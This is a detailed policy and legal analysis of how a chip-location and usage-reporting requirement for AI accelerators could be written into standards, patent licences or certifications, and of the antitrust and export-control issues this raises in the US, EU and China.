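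An IEEE project starts with a request that defines what the standard will cover. The IEEE's standards board must approve the request, and normally gives the group four years to finish. When writing the request, the drafter chooses between amending an existing standard and starting a new one. An amendment to Ethernet could reach every accelerator that uses the new version, but Ethernet engineers could reasonably object that a location report has nothing to do with moving data between machines. A separate standard for accelerator reports would avoid that objection, but chips could connect to other hardware without following it.

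A working group then writes the text. In IEEE standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, so the condition is mandatory only if the clause uses "shall". The clause should also require only what the maker can control, so "shall be able to sign a location report" is better than "shall send a report every day".

The finished draft goes to a vote. To pass, at least 75 percent of the voters must return a ballot, and at least 75 percent of the yes and no votes must be yes. If 40 companies sign up to vote, 32 return ballots and two of those abstain, the draft needs 23 of the remaining 30 votes, so eight companies can defeat it. Opponents can list the changes that would win them over, and the easiest concession is to change "shall" to "may", which makes the requirement optional. In consortia, which write many chip standards, a board of leading members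 often makes the final decision. A drafter there has fewer people to persuade, but each has more power to block the clause.

The IEEE asks owners of patents that may be essential to promise to license them. An owner can refuse, which gives an opponent of the clause a second way to obstruct it. Refusals became much more common after the IEEE tightened its patent policy in 2015. In 2019 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards bodies, declined to approve two proposed amendments to the Wi-Fi standard because of such refusals, according to Bird & Bird's *A Review of SDO IPR Policies*. Contreras notes that some bodies also forbid discussion of licence terms at their meetings. A working group under such a rule can write the reporting duty as a technical requirement, but it can't negotiate the patent licences that might enforce it.

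A separate organisation often does the testing. The Wi-Fi Alliance, a trade group, tests products and owns the Wi-Fi logo. A maker can sell a router that fails the test, but not with the logo on the box. A logo has some advantages over a patent as a means of enforcement. It doesn't expire as long as its owner keeps using and renewing it, and a FRAND promise about patents doesn't cover it.

The drafter can therefore give the condition three forms:

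| Form | Position of a chip without the feature | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory clause | It doesn't conform to the standard | Opponents can vote the clause down or keep using an older version |
| Optional clause | It conforms | Makers can ignore the clause |
| Separate certificate | It conforms, but can't carry the certificate's mark | Buyers have to insist on the mark |

Even an optional clause is useful, because it settles the message format and the test, so a large buyer or a legislature can demand the feature without having to design it. The separate certificate has the same advantage and doesn't require everyone who uses the interface to consent. But competing chip makers may have a competition-law problem if they agree among themselves to buy or connect only certified products.

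### What a FRAND promise lets a patent owner demand

A chip maker that follows a standard usually needs licences to the patents in it, so a drafter might hope to enforce the condition through those patents. Under a FRAND promise, the patent owner can ask for a royalty and for ordinary licence terms, such as how long the licence lasts and which products it covers. Some owners also ask for "defensive suspension", which lets them suspend the licence if the manufacturer threatens to sue them, and Contreras describes disputes over this term.

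An owner that added the example condition to its licence could argue that FRAND has always covered more than price, that a $10 feature is a small burden on a $30,000 accelerator, and that every licensee has the same duty. It could also point out that the reports go to an independent recipient, so the owner gains nothing from them.

The chip maker would reply that it is a willing licensee, since it has offered to pay the full royalty, and that the owner is withholding the licence for a reason unrelated to the patent. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, has a form on which patent owners offer licences to "an unrestricted number of applicants". Its policy is that such patents must be accessible to everybody "without undue constraints". If one owner can demand a reporting feature, so can the other nineteen in the royalty-stacking example, each with its own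 format and recipient.

The chip maker has the better case. The owner made its promise so that companies could safely build products around the standard, and adding a duty afterwards defeats that purpose. American courts have let manufacturers enforce these promises. In 2013 a jury ordered Motorola to pay Microsoft $14.5 million for breaking its FRAND commitments on Wi-Fi and video patents, and an appeals court upheld the award in 2015.

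Even if a patent owner persuaded a court that its safety term was reasonable, it might only win money. In *Apple v. Motorola* (2014), a US appeals court refused to rule out injunctions for patents under a FRAND promise, but said that owners who had made that promise might struggle to justify one. Without an injunction, the chip maker could keep selling accelerators that lack the feature and pay for the patent.

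The owner's position is much stronger if the reporting duty is part of the standard. ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, limits its members' licensing promises to equipment "fully conforming" to the standard. If the clause is mandatory, an accelerator without the feature doesn't conform, so the owner never promised to license it. The promise still applies if the clause is optional, because the accelerator then conforms without the feature.

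The IEEE's 2015 wording is less helpful. It covers any product that conforms to "any mandatory or optional portion" of a binding clause, so a chip maker could leave out the reports and still claim a licence for the parts of the standard it follows. A drafter who wants to rely on patents should therefore compare the standards bodies' patent policies before choosing a body. The clause also has to go into a new version of the standard, because ETSI's promises are irrevocable and a maker could keep using the old version under the old promise.

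### Whether chip makers can ask for a licence at all

The argument so far assumes that the chip maker takes the licence. In the phone industry, patent owners have mostly licensed companies that make finished phones. A one percent royalty is 20 cents on a $20 chip but $5 on a $500 phone. A licence to the chip maker could also exhaust the patent, so the owner couldn't charge the phone maker for the same invention.

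Companies that use other firms' patents tend to favour "license to all", under which any company in the supply chain can demand a licence. The Fair Standards Alliance, an industry group, made this case in June 2020 by collecting passages from standards bodies' policies, such as promises to license "all applicants". In an essay that October, Contreras similarly argued that many policies expressly require licences at every level, and that courts should interpret ambiguous ones according to what their drafters intended and how members understood them.

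Patent owners prefer "access for all", under which chip makers can use the technology without getting their own licence. A phone maker's licence can include "have-made" rights, which let it buy chips from an unlicensed supplier. Alternatively, the patent owner can choose not to sue chip makers. Bird & Bird sides with the patent owners, arguing that a component usually can't conform to a phone standard because it can't receive and answer a radio signal without the rest of the phone. It compares the promise to license "all applicants" to a rule that a swimming pool must be open to all, which doesn't mean the pool has to admit windsurfers.

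Blumenfeld (2021), in *Does FRAND or Competition Law Mandate Licensing Chips?*, adds that companies have licensed finished devices for about thirty years without objections from standards bodies. He also disputes the link between the royalty price and whether the licence covers the chip or the device, since a royalty on a chip could still reflect the invention's value to the phone.

The two papers disagree about whether the IEEE's 2015 policy requires patent owners to grant licences for chips. The policy expressly lists components and sub-assemblies among the products for which they must grant licences. Blumenfeld accepts that this includes chips, as did the US Justice Department in 2015. Bird & Bird says it doesn't, because a component must still conform to part of the standard. Its argument is fair for components that can't conform by themselves, but it doesn't exclude chips that can.

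Courts have leaned towards the patent owners. In 2018 a federal judge in California held that the policies of two American standards bodies required Qualcomm to license rival chip makers. An appeals court threw out her rulings in 2020 and found that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license its rivals. German courts rejected similar arguments that year in cases that Nokia and Sharp brought against the car maker Daimler. A court in Düsseldorf then referred the question to the EU's highest court, but Nokia and Daimler settled in 2021 before that court could answer.

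The IEEE's experience may also discourage other bodies from adopting its policy. In September 2020 the Justice Department suggested that the IEEE reconsider the policy's 2015 wording, and from 2023 the IEEE relaxed its rules on royalties and injunctions.

Patent owners would have difficulty imposing a safety-feature condition whether they must license chip makers or only makers of finished devices. If they must license chip makers, an owner can put the condition in its contract with the accelerator's designer, but the designer can object that it breaches the owner's promise to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. If they need only license finished devices, the designer may never sign a licence. The owner would then have to bind the server makers and cloud companies that buy the chips, and rely on them to reject chips without the feature. This would require many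 more contracts, although some of those companies also control the data centre's firewall and could let the chips' reports through.

The phone cases may not fully apply to accelerators. A phone's modem chip needs an antenna and other parts before it can respond to a signal, but an accelerator with a built-in Ethernet port or memory interface handles most or all of its side of the communication within the chip package. Its maker therefore probably has a stronger claim than a modem chip's maker that its product conforms to the standard, and a stronger claim to a licence.

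### Precedents from Wi-Fi, Windows and wiretapping

Patents are an unreliable way to enforce a safety clause, but other kinds of pressure have spread security features through whole industries.

Wi-Fi is the clearest success for a certification mark. In 2001 researchers showed how to break WEP, the encryption in early Wi-Fi products. The IEEE was still working on a full replacement, so the Wi-Fi Alliance adopted part of the unfinished draft as WPA and began certifying products for it in April 2003. Later that year it made WPA compulsory for newly certified products. It introduced the stronger WPA2 in September 2004 and made it compulsory in March 2006, then introduced WPA3 in June 2018 and made it compulsory in July 2020.

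A drafter could copy the Wi-Fi timetable and make the feature compulsory after a voluntary period of eighteen months to two years. But Wi-Fi customers wanted encryption, and shoppers used the logo to choose a router that would work with their laptops. A cloud company spending billions of dollars on accelerators does its own testing and doesn't need a logo. The Wi-Fi rule also only required products to support WPA, so the owner of a certified router could still run an open network. The owner of a certified accelerator could similarly block its reports.

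The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip for PCs, spread much more slowly. Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed an alliance in 1999 to develop the specification, which the alliance's successor, the Trusted Computing Group, now maintains. A TPM stores keys and can sign a record of the software a computer started with, so it provides attestation much like an accelerator's root of trust. For years PC makers could choose whether to include one. The US Defense Department began requiring TPMs in new computers in 2007, and Microsoft required version 2.0 in most new Windows 10 PCs from July 2016. Windows 11, released in October 2021, officially runs only on PCs with version 2.0.

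Almost every new Windows PC now includes a TPM. The specification had been available for two decades, but the chip became practically compulsory only when Microsoft, which controlled the operating system on most PCs, required it. The requirement was unpopular with owners of older machines, many of whom found ways around the check. No company has comparable control over the software for all accelerators. Mueller and Yoo say Nvidia's CUDA was an industry standard in practice, but CUDA is made for Nvidia's own chips, so Nvidia couldn't use it to impose a reporting feature on Google or Amazon.

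A law can give companies the missing incentive to adopt a standard. The US Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), passed in October 1994, requires phone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps, but forbids law enforcement agencies from dictating the design of the equipment. Under the act's safe harbour, a company that follows a published industry standard for wiretapping counts as complying. If the industry fails to write a standard, or someone considers the standard inadequate, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can set the requirements.

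Two industry bodies published such a standard, J-STD-025, in December 1997. It included a location report, which identified the cell tower a mobile phone was using at the start and end of a call. The FBI complained that the standard lacked nine capabilities it wanted, and privacy groups complained that the location report went beyond the law. In 1999 the FCC kept the location report and ordered six of the FBI's nine additions. A court struck down four of the six in 2000 because the FCC hadn't justified them properly, and the FCC restored them in 2002. The FCC also moved the deadline for the basic standard from October 1998 to June 2000.

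CALEA is probably the best model for combining a law with a standard. Phone companies did build the wiretap feature it required, although intruders have since broken into some wiretap systems. Congress could treat any accelerator that meets a named standard as satisfying the Chip Security Act. Chip makers would then have a reason to write the standard quickly and follow it, and a regulator could fill any gaps. But nearly six years passed between CALEA's enactment and its basic compliance deadline, and an accelerator standard might take as long if chip makers and the government disagreed about what to report.

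Internet engineers refused to do the same work. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises the internet's core protocols, has no formal membership, and anyone can join its discussions. In 1999 its participants debated whether to build wiretapping into their protocols. In May 2000 its leadership announced in RFC 2804 that the IETF would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. RFC 2804 explained that laws differ between countries, while the IETF's standards are for the whole world, and that wiretapping features make systems more complicated and therefore less secure.

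The IETF's refusal kept wiretapping out of its own standards but not out of internet equipment. Other bodies, including ETSI, wrote the wiretapping specifications. The IETF had said in RFC 2804 that wiretapping designs should be open to inspection, and in 2004 it published Cisco's design as an informational document, which is not a standard. The FCC extended CALEA to broadband providers in 2005.

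RFC 2804 defines wiretapping as happening without the communicating parties' knowledge. The example condition wouldn't meet that definition, because the accelerator's owner knows about the reports, which don't contain customers' messages. The IETF's practical objections still apply, though. Engineers from several countries would have to agree on who receives the reports, and some of those engineers would work for companies that the feature is meant to monitor.

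### Working with listed Chinese companies

Huawei would be an obvious participant in an international group on accelerators. But it is on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that generally cannot receive American technology without an export licence. When the department added Huawei in May 2019, American companies became unsure what they could say at meetings Huawei attended. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the department's export-control office, some stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, and the bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to meet.

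The Bureau first allowed work with Huawei on 5G standards, then issued broader exemptions in 2020 and 2022. In July 2024 it removed certain standards work from export control, regardless of who takes part. The technology or software must be low-level or belong to specified categories of cryptography, and the standard must be public or the participants must intend to publish it. A standards body that charges for membership can still meet the second condition, as long as anyone interested can join. The exemption continues after publication and includes conformance testing.

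Most of the example condition would probably fit within these limits. American engineers could discuss message formats, signature methods and test procedures with Huawei if the technology fell into the permitted categories. But the exemption would not let them explain in detail how an advanced accelerator counts its operations if that revealed controlled design information. The new licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries also cover software and technology related to advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company may therefore also need to be careful about what it shares with colleagues in those five countries.

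The exemption also covers only technology and software, so an American maker would still need any licence that applies before sending a sample accelerator to a foreign test laboratory. A standard with secret parts, such as a confidential list of tamper tests, might not count as published.

In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the Entity List's limits to companies at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended the change. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. If the rule returns, a standards body that shares anything outside the exemption will have to find out who owns its members.

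### The SL5 draft and what buyers could demand

AI companies are already discussing a security standard for their accelerators, and as buyers they could require suppliers to meet it. Security Level 5, or SL5, is meant to protect AI systems against the most capable governments. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to prepare and up to $1 billion to spend. The first draft is dated March 2026 and was published in May. Its acknowledgements list security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic as contributors, though this doesn't commit either company to the standard.

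The draft concentrates on features that take years to develop. Accelerators that handle the most sensitive models would need:

- a root of trust with its own identity key, and attestation that an outsider can check without trusting the host CPU
- memory that the host can't read unless the accelerator allows it
- encryption on the links between accelerators, such as NVLink and UALink
- tamper protection for the computing cores and memory as well as the root of trust
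- a check that all firmware and other code has a valid signature before it runs

Current chips don't meet all these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell, for instance, memory isolation depends partly on the CPU, and Nvidia's security model doesn't cover physical attacks.

Thiergart and colleagues advise AI companies to write the features into their purchase contracts while the chips are still being designed, and to test a sample before accepting delivery. This is like the separate-certificate approach, except that buyers test the chips themselves instead of relying on a certificate. If a few of the largest buyers made the same demand, chip makers would have a commercial reason to meet it without a vote by a standards body.

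Hardware built to the draft would have much of what the example condition needs, but the draft doesn't require chips to report their location or usage to outsiders. Its purpose is to keep information inside the data centre. The most sensitive accelerators would be on a network with no outside connection, so a distant landmark couldn't ping them and they couldn't send usage reports over the internet. The draft's example of an identity key is one the manufacturer embeds in the chip, but for a reporting condition it would be better for the chip to create its own.

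Adding reporting to SL5 would require another way to get the reports out of the facility. An operator could carry signed usage totals out on an encrypted drive, much as the draft already allows for large transfers between the most protected areas. An inspector could check location by visiting the site and challenging the chips there.

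## Clearing competition law

Competition law is strictest with companies whose technology is hard to replace, and a safety-feature condition depends on exactly that kind of technology.

Competition law treats one company's decisions differently from agreements between competitors. If Nvidia alone adds the example condition to its NVLink Fusion licence, the main issue is whether Nvidia is dominant and uses the condition to shut out rivals. If Nvidia, AMD and Google agree to adopt the condition, the agreement can be illegal even if none of them is dominant.

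### When one owner imposes the condition

In the United States, the Sherman Act makes it illegal to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out rivals. High prices and hard bargaining alone don't violate it. The most relevant case is *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), in which the Federal Trade Commission challenged Qualcomm for refusing to license its patents to rival chip makers and for refusing to sell chips to phone makers that hadn't taken a patent licence.

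The appeals court looked for harm to Qualcomm's rivals in the chip market and found none, as Kacedon, Hines and Specht (2020) explain. Phone makers may have paid too much, but they were Qualcomm's customers, not its competitors. Phone makers also owed Qualcomm the same royalty whoever made their chips, so the policy didn't favour Qualcomm's own chips. The court didn't decide whether Qualcomm had broken its FRAND promise, but it was sympathetic to the argument that antitrust law isn't the right remedy for such disputes.

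By that reasoning, the example condition is fairly safe if it is neutral. If Nvidia required reports from both its licensees' accelerators and its own GPUs, every maker would bear a similar cost, and a cloud company would have no antitrust case over higher prices. If Nvidia exempted its own GPUs, each licensee would pay $10 a chip that Nvidia didn't, which is the kind of harm to rivals that was missing in *Qualcomm*. The ruling binds federal courts in California, where Nvidia is based, but not those in Delaware, where Arm and Qualcomm have been in litigation.

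An owner also has more freedom with new licences than with old ones. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen stopped selling a joint ticket with the fourth after years of profitable cooperation. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against it. If Arm cancelled existing licences to force makers to report, its conduct would resemble that case much more than if it added a reporting condition to licences for its next architecture. The FTC would probably notice the cancellations, because it is already investigating whether Arm is restricting access to its designs.

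European law is harder on dominant companies. Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids them to abuse their position, and the Commission adopted new guidelines on such abuse in September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026), a company with less than 40 percent of a market is unlikely to be dominant. Nvidia sells far more than 40 percent of AI accelerators. Under the guidelines, the Commission presumes that certain practices are harmful, including deals that require a customer to buy only from the dominant company. The example condition isn't one of these, because a licensee could still use other links. An authority would therefore probably have to show that the condition tends to exclude competitors.

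Safety is a weak defence in Europe when a company acts on its own judgement. Hilti made nail guns and used its control of the guns' cartridges to stop builders from using other companies' nails, which it said were unsafe. In 1991 an EU court rejected this defence. Britain had laws against dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, and Hilti hadn't asked those authorities to act. The court held that it is not a dominant company's role to remove products from the market because it considers them dangerous.

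The example condition is milder, because it adds a feature and doesn't ban anyone's product. But Nvidia would still have to explain why it, and not a government, had decided that rival accelerators needed the feature. A written request from a regulator would help. Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds at least serves audits by the US Commerce Department. But it exempts American neoclouds, and Article 102 also forbids a dominant company from putting some customers at a disadvantage by treating them worse than others in the same position. A European neocloud could make that complaint to a regulator that already knows Nvidia well. *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France's competition authority had almost finished a long investigation of the company by July.

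### The EU's 2026 rules for technology licences

A licence is an agreement, so it also falls under Article 101, the EU's rule on anticompetitive agreements. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/877* (2026) exempts many technology licences between two companies. It took effect on 1 May 2026 and covers patents, secret know-how, software copyright and chip layouts, so architecture licences and licences for design blocks can both qualify.

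The exemption covers a licence between competitors only if their combined market share is at most 20 percent, and a licence between non-competitors only if each has at most 30 percent. A technology's share includes the sales of everyone who uses it. If Arm-based chips accounted for 35 percent of sales in a market, Arm's share would be 35 percent even if it made none of the chips, and the exemption wouldn't cover its licences there. NVLink is even further over the limit, because Nvidia puts it in its own GPUs. A licence above these limits isn't presumed illegal, but the companies have to work out for themselves whether it is lawful.

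Several details of the regulation affect how the condition should be written:

- Between competitors, a licence loses the whole exemption if it restricts the licensee's use of its own technology. Arm shouldn't require a maker to replace its own root of trust with Arm's.
- Limits on where or to whom a licensee may sell can also remove the exemption. A duty to report a chip's location is much safer than a ban on selling to certain places.
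- A term that makes the licensee bind its buyers, like the customer clause in the draft, has to satisfy separate EU rules on distribution.
- If two companies weren't competitors when they signed but became competitors later, the more lenient list of forbidden terms continues to apply until they materially change the licence.

The last point matters to Arm, which has only just begun to sell chips. Adding the example condition to an old licence could well count as a material change. Arm and the licensee would then come under the stricter rules for competitors, and the licensee could cite this as a reason not to amend the licence.

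### China's case against Nvidia

China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids dominant companies from imposing unreasonable conditions without good reason, and presumes that a company with half the market is dominant. It also applies to conduct abroad that affects competition in China.

Nvidia has been subject to more specific duties since April 2020, when China's market regulator approved its $7 billion purchase of the networking company Mellanox. The regulator attached seven conditions and kept two of them secret. EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* (2026) reports that the public ones bar Nvidia from forcing customers to buy products together or accept unreasonable terms, and require it to keep supplying China on FRAND terms. Nvidia's accelerators must work with other companies' networking equipment, and Mellanox's equipment with other companies'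 accelerators. Nvidia must also protect information it receives from other manufacturers.

The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024, a week after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports. Nine months later it reached a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken both the competition law and the Mellanox conditions. Nvidia says the regulator is faulting it for obeying American export rules, which let it offer Chinese customers only weaker chips (Stan, 2026, *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval*). As of early December 2026, the regulator hadn't published its final conclusions. Since April, Nvidia has been able to ask the regulator to lift the conditions, but they bind it until the regulator agrees.

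The example condition could break several of these terms. The regulator might call compulsory location reports an unreasonable condition of sale. If Nvidia's network cards refused to carry data for any accelerator that couldn't sign a challenge, they would stop working with some rivals' accelerators. And if the reports gave Nvidia usage figures for rivals' accelerators, it would hold the kind of information about other manufacturers that it promised to protect.

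If Nvidia's account of the finding is right, China doesn't accept compliance with American law as a defence, so a US statute requiring the feature wouldn't protect a company there. China can also use merger approvals as leverage. An owner that needs Chinese consent for an acquisition may have to drop the condition to get it.

China could also copy the method. Chinese companies own about a third of declared standard-essential patents, according to the legal scholar Wentong Zheng, and Huawei is one of the five largest holders for 5G. If Arm can demand location reports, Huawei could demand that they be sent to a recipient in Beijing, although its FRAND promises would make this harder.

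### When competitors agree on the condition

American courts judge most agreements between companies on standards under the rule of reason. The challenger must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then point to benefits for competition, such as better products or lower costs. If they succeed, the challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefits. Courts skip this analysis for price-fixing and some boycotts, which are illegal regardless of the justification.

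The drafter's main worry is a boycott. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a trade association tested gas burners and gave a seal to those it approved. Its members included gas companies and makers of competing burners. Radiant said the association had twice refused its burner the seal without using objective tests, though the burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones. It also said that gas companies wouldn't supply gas for the burner. The Supreme Court let the case proceed, holding that the refusal to supply gas, as alleged, was an illegal boycott even if Radiant was too small for the public to notice its loss.

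The association's seal created antitrust risk because a burner without it couldn't get gas. An accelerator certificate that buyers can ignore carries much less risk. The riskiest version would be a joint refusal by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron to sell high-bandwidth memory for uncertified accelerators. The Supreme Court has since narrowed the automatic ban on boycotts, but the ban still tends to cover groups that control something their targets need to compete.

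Standards bodies can also be liable for what their volunteers do. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), Hydrolevel made a safety device that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water was low. An executive of the leading maker of such devices helped run the society's boiler committee. He helped write a letter asking whether a device like Hydrolevel's met the society's safety code. The committee's chairman wrote an unfavourable reply, which the leading maker's sales staff showed to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing. A body that certifies accelerators should therefore keep a maker's employees away from any ruling on a rival's chip.

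In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), Indian Head wanted a widely used electrical code to permit plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the change, which lost by 394 votes to 390. They argued that because many governments adopt the code, their campaign was in effect lobbying, which competition law protects. The Supreme Court disagreed, since a private association whose members have money at stake isn't a legislature. A coalition that packed a meeting to pass the example condition would have the same problem claiming that protection.

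None of these cases lets companies defend a restriction simply by saying that it makes the public safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Companies that agree on the example condition would therefore have a weak defence if they cited only its value in catching smugglers. They need benefits that count in a competition case, and could argue that a shared test saves each buyer from designing its own, or that trusted location reports open up more export markets.

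### Agreements about patents and shared licences

*Princo v. ITC* (2010) was about a choice between technologies. Philips and Sony developed the standard for recordable CDs and licensed their patents together. Princo, a disc maker, took a licence and then stopped paying. It argued that Philips couldn't enforce its patents because Philips and Sony had agreed to suppress an alternative method that Sony had invented. The appeals court ruled for Philips. It held that such an agreement, even if it existed, wasn't a misuse of the patents Philips was enforcing, and that Princo hadn't shown that Sony's method would have become a real competitor. Chip companies can therefore probably choose one message format or metering method and still enforce their patents, but the ruling doesn't excuse an agreement to keep a workable rival off the market.

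The V-chip case is a closer match because it involved a compulsory feature and an industry standard. The V-chip lets parents block violent or sexual programmes. US regulators required it in televisions made from 2000 but left the industry to write the standard. A trade association's search found 43 patents that might cover the feature and ranked one owned by Soundview first among the six most relevant. Soundview offered licences in November 1998 and said it got no reply. It later alleged that the manufacturers had agreed to pay no more than 5 cents a television.

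In *Sony Electronics, Inc. v. Soundview Technologies, Inc* (2001), a judge in the US District Court for the District of Connecticut let the claim go ahead because buyers who agree on a maximum price can break the law just as sellers can, and the manufacturers' right to lobby and to sue over patents didn't cover an agreement on price. The same judge dismissed the claim in *Sony Electronics, Inc., et al. v. Soundview Technologies, Inc* (2003) because no manufacturer's televisions used the patented method, so Soundview would have sold no licences even without an agreement. Nobody established whether the manufacturers had agreed on a price.

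Accelerator makers could easily face the same problem if outsiders own patents on signed location reports or protected meters. Even if the law requires the feature, the makers may not agree among themselves on what they will pay for it. They can safely reach the same position separately. The judge contrasted the V-chip case with *Shapiro v. General Motors* (1979), in which the three big American carmakers each insisted on paying no royalties on a patented seat-belt part. The carmakers won because nobody could show that they had agreed to refuse.

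Some lawyers wanted standards bodies to be able to bargain collectively with patent owners before choosing a technology, when the owners have the least power. The American Antitrust Institute (2004) supported this but noted that fear of price-fixing claims had discouraged bodies from trying it. A safer method is to ask each patent owner to publish its most demanding terms before the vote, so engineers can compare costs without negotiating together.

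RealNetworks brought the most direct challenge to a shared protection licence. After the film studios stopped it from selling DVD-copying software, it claimed that they and the DVD Copy Control Association had organised a boycott by collectively refusing to license copying. Studios held six of the twelve seats on the association's board. The federal court in San Francisco dismissed the claim in *Realnetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Association, Inc* (2010). RealNetworks' only loss was the delay to its product, which the court had caused by banning software that probably broke copyright law. The CSS licence also didn't oblige studios to release films only on scrambled discs, so RealNetworks could still ask each studio for copies in another form. Two months later, RealNetworks settled and accepted a permanent ban, according to Loeb & Loeb's *RealNetworks, Inc., et al. v. DVD Copy Control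 Association* (2010).

A joint accelerator licence should leave its members similarly free to make, buy and connect chips outside the scheme. But the ruling provides only limited support, because RealNetworks never directly challenged the CSS licence. Copyright law also already protected the scrambling, whereas no such law protects an accelerator's reporting feature.

### What EU and Chinese law say about joint standards

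The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors set out four conditions for technical standards. A standard that meets them will generally not restrict competition:

- Anyone in the affected market can take part.
- The procedure is transparent.
- Nobody is obliged to comply.
- Everyone can get access to the standard on FRAND terms.

A standard with a mandatory reporting clause can still meet the third condition, because the word "shall" binds only those who choose to follow the standard, and a maker that dislikes the clause can use another link. Meeting the condition gets harder as other links disappear, and much harder if the members promise one another to make only compliant accelerators. Under the guidelines, such a promise can be a restriction "by object", meaning it is so harmful by nature that an authority doesn't have to prove its effects. The guidelines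 cite Philips' video-recorder standard of the 1970s, which obliged manufacturers to make only recorders and cassettes that followed it. They also give the example of a manufacturers' association that sets a standard and pressures others not to sell products that don't comply. Cloud companies that jointly threatened to boycott uncertified chips would look much the same.

A standard that fails one of the four conditions isn't automatically illegal. If it restricts competition, the companies must show that it brings real benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is necessary and that enough competition remains. The example condition has two problems. Most of the benefit of catching smugglers goes to the public, but the law mainly counts benefits to accelerator buyers. A standard should also generally cover no more than its aim requires, and two chips can exchange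 data without location information. A separate certificate for reporting is easier to defend than a clause in a link standard, because reporting is the certificate's whole purpose.

The guidelines treat sustainability standards somewhat differently. According to Mondaq's *The Commission takes a step in the right direction*, one condition for protection is that the standard puts no direct or indirect obligation on companies that don't want to take part. This condition protects outsiders, so members may have more room to bind one another. Developers of an AI safety standard could ask for similar treatment, but the Commission hasn't offered it.

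The Commission's closest experience with safety standards is probably its case on ship classification. Classification societies inspect ships and write technical rules for their safety. The leading societies belonged to an association that the Commission suspected of keeping others out. The societies kept their common safety standards, but in 2009 the association promised objective membership criteria and agreed to let outsiders join its technical working groups and see its rules.

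The reports create another risk. Monthly operation counts from every accelerator would show how much spare capacity each cloud company has, which would be useful to its competitors. Under the guidelines, a go-between that knowingly helps competitors exchange sensitive information can be liable along with them. The recipient should keep individual reports confidential and publish only totals that combine many companies.

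The 2026 exemption for technology licences wouldn't help owners who pooled their patents and made reporting a condition of the joint licence, because it doesn't cover patent pools. Skadden's *EU Adopts Revised Technology Licensing Rules* (2026) notes that the accompanying guidelines provide a separate safe harbour for pools but warn against using a pool to create an industry standard that shuts out alternatives.

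Chinese law forbids competitors from organising boycotts or restricting new technology, but it can exempt agreements that unify product standards. A reporting standard might qualify if Huawei had helped to write it and the reports went to a recipient that China trusted. The regulator would be very unlikely to grant an exemption if the reports went to the US government.

### Higher costs, entrenched incumbents and false motives

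Critics can fairly object that the same requirement costs a small maker more per chip than a large one. Suppose designing and testing the feature costs $2 million for each chip model, on top of the cost of the circuitry. A maker that sells two million chips pays $1 a chip, while a start-up that sells 20,000 pays $100. Waiting for the laboratory to test the chip could hurt the start-up even more, since a company with only one product earns nothing in the meantime, while a large maker can sell last year's chip. An incumbent could support the condition because it can bear the expense more easily than a start-up can.

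The expense is easier to fix than the delay. Even $100 is only a third of a percent of the price of a $30,000 accelerator, and a ready-made design that any maker can use would reduce the expense. The 60-day limit in the draft lets a start-up begin selling if the laboratory is slow, but it doesn't help one whose chip fails the first test and needs a new version, which could take most of a year. A drafter could reduce that risk by exempting makers that produce fewer than a certain number of chips, though this would leave some accelerators unmonitored.

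The condition could also make a dominant technology harder to replace. If governments came to rely on reports from NVLink systems, a customer might choose NVLink because it made export approval easier, even if another link was faster. The required meter might also suit today's GPUs but not a new kind of chip that does its arithmetic differently, and the company developing that chip could run out of money before the rule changed.

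The condition can partly meet this objection by requiring results instead of a particular design, letting every rival link use the same reports and test, and having an end date. It still has a real drawback, because it depends on the owner's market power and gives governments a reason to value that power. This favours attaching the condition to several competing technologies where possible, even though that takes more negotiation.

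Finally, any company that wants to restrict its rivals can call the restriction a safety measure. Hilti used safety to justify restricting rival nail makers, as the engineers did to justify restricting price competition. A court can't easily judge how much a location report reduces the danger from AI, so a false safety claim would be hard to disprove.

Courts can judge an owner's motive by checking whether it follows its own rule, whether it profits from the location reports, and whether it rejected a cheaper feature that worked as well. They can also ask who first wanted the condition. A claim of pretext would be much weaker if a government had publicly asked for location reports and an independent body had written the test than if Nvidia had announced the rule a month after a rival link started to sell well.

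### Reducing the legal risk

The drafter can take three precautions without any help from a government:

| Precaution | What it helps to prevent | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Let every affected maker join, vote and see drafts | Claims that rivals wrote the rule to exclude someone | Opponents can delay or weaken the condition, and export rules limit what American members can tell Huawei |
| Offer a complete reporting design free of royalties | Claims that the owner is forcing its own technology on others | An outsider may own a patent on the design, as Soundview claimed with the V-chip |
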